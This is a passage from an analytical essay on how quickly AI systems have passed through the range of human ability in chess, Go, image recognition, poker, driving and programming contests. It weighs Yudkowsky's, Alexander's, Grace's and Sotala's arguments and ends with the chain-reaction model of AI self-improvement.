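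If Yudkowsky is right, AI could pass through the human range almost unnoticed. Scott Alexander illustrated this with example dates in his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. An AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that human brains are so alike that it takes little extra design work to get from a machine as able as the village idiot to one as able as Einstein. The second is that a small amount of design work takes a short time. Yudkowsky supported the first by listing parts that both men's brains have, such as a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But mice have those parts too, so sharing them doesn't show that two brains are close in ability.

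Shared abilities are better evidence of a narrow human range than shared anatomy is. A reader, bob unwin9, replied that Einstein and the village idiot both learned a language without lessons, and both can recognise objects and work out what other people believe. The range may well be narrow for such abilities, but this doesn't show how wide it is for chess or physics, which people have to study.

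Katja Grace's data for AI Impacts are evidence against Yudkowsky's view that the human range is a narrow band, as Alexander acknowledged. If the band were narrow, programs should spend much longer below it than inside it, but chess programs spent almost no time below it and 49 years inside. Go programs took at most 19 years to pass beginners and at least another 30 to pass the experts. Image recognition fits Yudkowsky's view better, because programs spent at least 14 years below the level of an untrained person and then took three to eight years to reach that of a good trained one.

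### Alexander's explanations

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and wanted to reconcile it with Grace's data. He considered four explanations.

Grace argues that people's brains will differ in ability however hard it is to design a better brain, because harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part would improve it. Alexander objected that this doesn't explain the apparently huge gap between a mouse and an ordinary person. The seven cases can't show where human differences come from, but if Grace is right, the genetic similarity of two people is poor evidence about how long engineers will need to get a system from one person's level to the other's.

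Another explanation is that human brains evolved for other tasks and have to play chess in a roundabout way. Alexander imagined a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs a couple of operations a second. A weak chess player might be using the brain in a similar way, while a master has learned to use much more of its power. The human range would then be wide in chess and narrow in tasks that brains evolved to do.

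Alexander doubted this because of driving, which relies on vision and movement. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. But some other cases fit the explanation well. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, whereas machines took much longer to recognise objects as well as an untrained person and then improved quickly. Handling objects fits too. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an undated independent project with guidance from AI Impacts' Korzekwa, rated machines' dexterity as below human level except in specific tasks. Driving remains an exception, since cars now outperform the average driver on some streets but have not been shown to outperform the best.

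Alexander also suggested that a system might never be at "human level" in any simple sense, because it could be far above people in some parts of a task and far below them in others, with an average that happens to fall inside the human range. The cases support this idea more strongly than any of his essay's other claims. AlphaStar fought with superhuman precision but trapped its units behind its own buildings. GoogLeNet confused dog breeds less often than a trained person did, but programs were worse than people at recognising everyday objects. KataGo could beat any professional but lose to an amateur who knew one trick.

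Uneven abilities could also make Yudkowsky and Grace both right. Suppose a task has five parts, and machines pass the whole human range in each part within a month, but they do this for the first part in 2000, the second in 2005, and so on until the fifth in 2020. A graph of overall performance would show a twenty-year crossing. In driving, the weakest part matters most, because a car that handles everything except ice and animals still needs a human driver.

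Alexander's remaining explanation is that Hofstadter was right and the human range is enormous. He tried to measure it with the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Nobody knows which comparison is right. Raw brain size doesn't settle the question either. In one sample of 46 men it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cm³, a spread of 450 cm³, while the smallest of these brains was about 550 cm³ larger than a large chimpanzee's.

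Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites an average correlation of 0.4 between the two, so size accounts for only about 16% of the variation in intelligence. People's achievements vary much more than their brains do. The paper describes a long-running study of exceptionally talented young people, in which 19% of those at the one-in-10,000 level later earned patents, compared with about 1% of the general population. Ability may not explain the whole difference, since talented children may also get better schooling and more encouragement. Still, Einstein would be much further above the average person on a scale based on patents than on one based on anatomy.

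Alexander thought a wide human range would be both good and bad news. AI would take a long time to cross it in areas such as scientific planning, as it did in chess. But a wide range would also mean that evolution had greatly increased intelligence in a short time, so intelligence, like a hydrogen bomb, might be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He added that AI in 2017 did not fit this pattern, because every better chess engine took a lot of work. AlphaZero weakened that objection later that year, at least for board games, because DeepMind used nearly the same program for chess, shogi and Go.

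### Comparing the learners

Crossing the human range in chess took 49 years in one case and four hours in another. The range was the same both times, so the difference must lie in the systems and the conditions under which people built them. The next table compares the learners on four such conditions. The entries are judgements, and several could reasonably be different.

| Learner | Automatic score | Cheap experience | Large computing budget | Inherited a working method | Passed the best human |
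|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's draughts program | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| TD-Gammon | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Almost |
| KnightCap | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Giraffe | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In a restricted game |
| AlphaStar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoning models in programming contests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrowly |
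| ImageNet networks | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |
| Google's retinopathy network | No | No | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Driving systems | Rarely | No | Yes | Partly | No |

#### Human examples or outcomes

Every learner that passed the best human, or nearly did, trained on outcomes that a computer could score. Imitating human players left both AlphaGo's policy network and the first stage of AlphaStar weaker than those players. But an automatic score was not enough, since KnightCap, Giraffe and AlphaStar all had one and did not pass the best human. AlphaStar and the reasoning models also needed human examples to get started.

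Human experts depend on feedback too. Sotala draws on a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges are among the experts who perform well, and parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists are among those who don't. A forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon finds out whether it was right, while an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never learn the answer.

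Poor feedback therefore slows a crossing by making the domain harder for a machine to learn, but also speeds it up by leaving the best human less far ahead of a beginner. A program might quickly match experienced parole officers while predicting reoffending only slightly better than chance, but researchers would need reliable records of who reoffended to notice.

Some systems that learned from human labels may also have succeeded where they appear to have failed, since their answers are scored against human judgement.

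#### The price of experience

AlphaZero played about 19 million games in four hours, while Samuel's program had time for about 18 games in ten hours. Driving systems gain real experience only at the speed of traffic. The speed of gaining experience looks like a strong explanation for why some crossings are faster than others. But automatic scoring could also explain it, and we can't separate the two using the table, because no learner gained experience quickly without an automatic score. Samuel's program and KnightCap had automatic scores but gained experience slowly, and neither passed the experts. Their limited computing power may also explain that.

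Within 24 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat a network of the same design that DeepMind had trained on human games. This comparison seems cleaner, although the two networks also differed in how many games they learned from. The original AlphaGo's policy network learned from 160,000 human games and reached the level of a strong amateur. At its average rate, AlphaGo Zero played that many games in about two hours and twenty minutes, and after three hours it still chased captures like a beginner.

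So a network probably learned more from a good human game than from one of its own early games. Self-play still produced the stronger network because it kept generating new games, and those games kept getting better. This comparison is rough because the two networks had different designs. To separate the factors, researchers could train one network on a fixed number of human games and another on the results of the same number of self-play games, then repeat the test with more games.

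Cheap experience also has to be varied. KnightCap learned more from 308 games against people than from 600 against itself.

#### Computing power and investment

A commenter on the Slate Star Codex essay, cnq7, attributed the slow, steady rise of chess programs to the computing needed to look further ahead. Each further move multiplied the work. With 35 legal moves and ideal pruning, looking one half-move further (a move by one side) takes about √35, or 6, times as much computing, which is 2.6 doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a program can look one half-move further about every four years.

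Exponential growth in computing therefore produced roughly linear growth in search depth. The 49 years of the chess crossing would have included about 33 doublings of computing power, or 64 rating points per doubling, including the gains from better software. Human masters avoid most of the search because they recognise which moves deserve attention. cnq7 thought AlphaGo had made its leap by learning to do the same. Alexander was puzzled that millions of calculations and good judgement should so often give about equal results.

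*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a pessimistic view in which an AI that works on improving itself will soon stall, because each equal gain in performance requires many times more computing than the last. Yudkowsky contrasts this with human evolution, in which the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before. In chess, the growing need for computing slowed the crossing but did not stop it, because computing power was also growing exponentially.

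Money can speed this up. OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. That is about 18 doublings, which would have taken 27 years at one every 18 months. AlphaGo gained less from each doubling as its hardware grew. Going from one GPU to eight raised its rating by about 700 points, or more than 230 per doubling, while going from eight to 176, along with many more ordinary processors, added only about 56 per doubling.

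Another commenter, Kurt Dietrich, argued that progress on driverless cars was slow because their engineers could not rely on faster computers as chess programmers had. He also doubted that computers would get much faster. His point about driving has held up better than his doubt about hardware, at least if hardware is measured by the total computing power that companies can assemble. Google, Ford and General Motors all invested in driverless cars, but their spending did not reduce the time it takes to drive a real mile.

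#### Earlier research

A system that inherits a working method can train very quickly because people have already done the slow work of developing it. DeepMind worked out how to combine search with neural networks on Go, and AlphaZero then needed only hours to learn chess. Google's retinopathy network started from a network that already recognised everyday objects. The crossing in programming contests took about a year from the first reasoning model because language models already existed.

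The effects of inherited research and computing power are almost impossible to separate in these cases. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five came from two companies within about three years. All four used deep neural networks, thousands of processors and many of the same published techniques, so they are closer to one discovery applied four times than to four separate successes or near-successes.

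The projects' own results suggest that faster computers and better methods both mattered. A faster computer alone would not have fixed Samuel's learning method, and DeepMind attributed about 1,200 rating points in Go to better network designs.

TD-Gammon is the main exception, because it came close to the best players using a single workstation and drawing only modestly on earlier learning systems. How much errors hurt performance in a domain, and how close its champions are to perfect play, may matter as much as any of the four factors.

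#### A check from poker

Poker, which is not one of the seven cases, can serve as a small test of whether fast play and scoring make for a quick crossing. A computer can deal and score hands very quickly, but *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years in limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, from the better-than-average program Loki in 1997 to the practically unbeatable Cepheus in 2015.

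The method time was shorter, at about eight years. Cepheus used a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, which the University of Alberta had used in an earlier poker program, Polaris, in 2007. The method goes through the possible hands repeatedly. At each decision, it works out how much better the program would have done with a different action and adds the difference to that action's "regret". It then makes the actions with the most accumulated regret more likely.

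The last stretch to beating professionals was even faster in no-limit hold 'em, where players can bet any amount. In 2015 four professionals won more chips than the program Claudico, which sometimes bet $19,000 to win a $700 pot. Two years later its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a wide margin. Practice that is easy to run and accurately scored seems to shorten the time a good method needs, but people in 1997 could not tell from such practice which method to use.

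### Domains nobody counts

Most of the domains above became well known because a machine had beaten a champion, or because a company expected one to, so a list of them will contain too many quick crossings. Suppose ten domains enter the human range in the year 2000, and their crossings take 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years. The average is 27.5 years, but the five crossings finished by 2026 average only 15 years.

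Statisticians call the missing information censoring. They handle it by keeping the unfinished cases and recording how long each has lasted so far. In the example, half of the ten domains have finished by the 25th year, so the typical crossing takes at least that long. Driving counts as "more than 38 years" of method time.

Another kind of selection works in the opposite direction. Alexander wondered why machines so often end up within the human range. A commenter, alexsloat, answered that people only hold contests where both sides have a chance. Nobody organises an arithmetic match between a person and a spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet would easily win, or a campaigning match between a computer and a politician, because the politician would.

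Slow crossings are easier to notice than fast ones. If domains enter the human range at random times, one that stays there for 50 years is ten times as likely to be there in any given year as one that stays for five. Machines may have gone straight past people in many small tasks, such as adding long columns of figures, without anyone recording a crossing. Researchers who look for interesting contests between people and machines will mostly find domains where progress is slow.

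The two biases don't necessarily cancel out. Which one dominates depends on whether the list's compiler looks for famous victories or long records of progress. Press accounts of AlphaZero mainly have the first bias. Grace's data may have the second, because a good graph requires decades of programs and ratings.

Learners that stalled below the best humans are harder to find than learners that passed them, but the history of games includes several, among them Samuel's program, NeuroChess, KnightCap, Giraffe and the neural networks that learned to play Go on small boards in the 1990s. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a 2011 program that was trained to sort patterns into two categories. After the same amount of training, people were wrong 13.7% of the time and the program 50%, no better than chance. The program measured local details and could not detect symmetry or whether one shape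 lay inside another.

AlphaStar, AlphaCode and AlphaProof need a separate label, because their developers stopped working on them before anyone knew whether the systems had reached a limit. Counting them as failures would bias the evidence against the claim that crossings are quick, but leaving them out would bias it in favour.

The project also shows how much the measured speed of a crossing depends on the definition of human performance. In its timeline, machines went from average to superhuman at ImageNet between 2015 and 2017, with the well-known 5.1% error as the average and half of it as superhuman. But the 5.1% belongs to one practised annotator, not an average person. For text summarisation, the project's figures are more than 47 years from IBM's first attempt, in 1958, to beginner level, and another 14 years to the average human. People rarely mention text summarisation as a slow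 crossing, probably because no machine has beaten a human champion at it in a match.

Researchers would have to choose a fair sample before anyone knew the results. They could draw tasks at random from a list of what people do at work, including tasks with no standard score, such as calming a frightened patient or finding a leak. For each task they would fix a test, a beginner's score and the best human's score. They would then record every serious attempt to train a system, including unpublished ones, and keep tracking the tasks that machines had not mastered. Adamczewski and Bloom did something similar on a small scale when they chose 68 open conjectures and a budget before testing any model.

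### From one domain to general ability

Yudkowsky's diagram is about general intelligence, while Grace's data are about single skills. The table therefore can't show how fast a general system would pass people, though it may still be relevant if the same conditions apply to many skills.

Sotala analyses human and machine expertise in the same terms. He describes expertise as a stock of mental representations that let an expert see at once what matters and what to do. In an example he takes from the psychologist Gary Klein, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because the fire was too hot, too quiet and hardly affected by water. The floor collapsed just after they left. The lieutenant did not know about the fire in the basement, but he could tell from his experience of other kitchen fires that something was wrong.

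On this account, an AI could pass human experts quickly in many domains. Human intelligence is limited by things like the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain consumes, which seem unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. It would be a strange coincidence if learning became much harder at exactly the point where those limits stopped human intelligence from evolving further. A machine could also hold more of a problem in working memory and learn from millions of examples in parallel.

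Sotala adds that gaining experience need not be slow. Chess players improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it and checking the answer, and they spend more time on this than on playing opponents. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations or scientific papers. He expected mathematics and software security to need little contact with the outside world, and suggested combining a program that checks proofs with a learning system that is good at predicting which steps to try, which is almost exactly what AlphaProof later did.

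Forecasting gives some idea of how much room there is above ordinary human ability. In a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. They probably did not consider vastly more factors. If a modest improvement in method can triple how far ahead people can predict, a machine might also gain a lot from one.

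The strongest case against a quick general crossing also draws on Sotala's material. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop skilled intuition only in environments with stable patterns, and only after long practice with quick, clear feedback. Many important questions offer neither stable patterns nor quick feedback. Even good forecasters do little better than guessing when they predict politics three to five years ahead. More intelligence can't extract a pattern that isn't in the data. Bill Hibbard, whom Sotala cites as a critic, also argues that an AI would need time to interact with the world to gain the knowledge it needs.

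Sotala thinks recordings partly answer Hibbard. They work well for predicting what people will do next, but they contain only the actions people took. A million hours of video can teach a car how drivers usually behave at a junction without showing what would have happened if one of them had turned a second later. The same limitation held back imitation in Go and driving. To learn what would have happened, the program has to try the action or simulate it, and simulating human behaviour well requires it to already understand people well.

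Sotala himself gives a reason not to generalise from games. Fields with clear, objective standards of performance are the easiest for AI to master, and he thought they were basically the only ones within reach of the methods of his day. Human experts in such fields come to rely on specialised representations, and general intelligence eventually matters less. A quick crossing in Go is therefore weak evidence about the abilities that distinguish Einstein from an ordinary person.

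The reasoning models are better evidence, because one general system improved at both mathematics and programming. But answers in both domains can be checked, so feedback could explain the improvement as well as a rise in general ability could. A more informative test would use a domain where feedback is slow or unclear and nobody had trained the model directly. If the model passed the experts there soon after passing those in mathematics, feedback could not be the whole explanation.

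Even a quick crossing in many domains would not settle whether AI can improve itself without limit. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission causes *k* further fissions on average. If each gain in an AI's ability leads to a further gain *k* times as large, and *k* is below 1, an initial gain of 1 grows to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

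When one gain in an AI's ability leads to another, *k* is the size of each gain relative to the one before. If *k* is 0.5, the total improvement levels off at twice the initial gain. If *k* is above 1, the gains keep growing. AlphaZero's *k* was practically zero, because getting better at chess did not help it design a better learner. Skill at programming and mathematics could help an AI build better AI, but contest scores don't measure how much.
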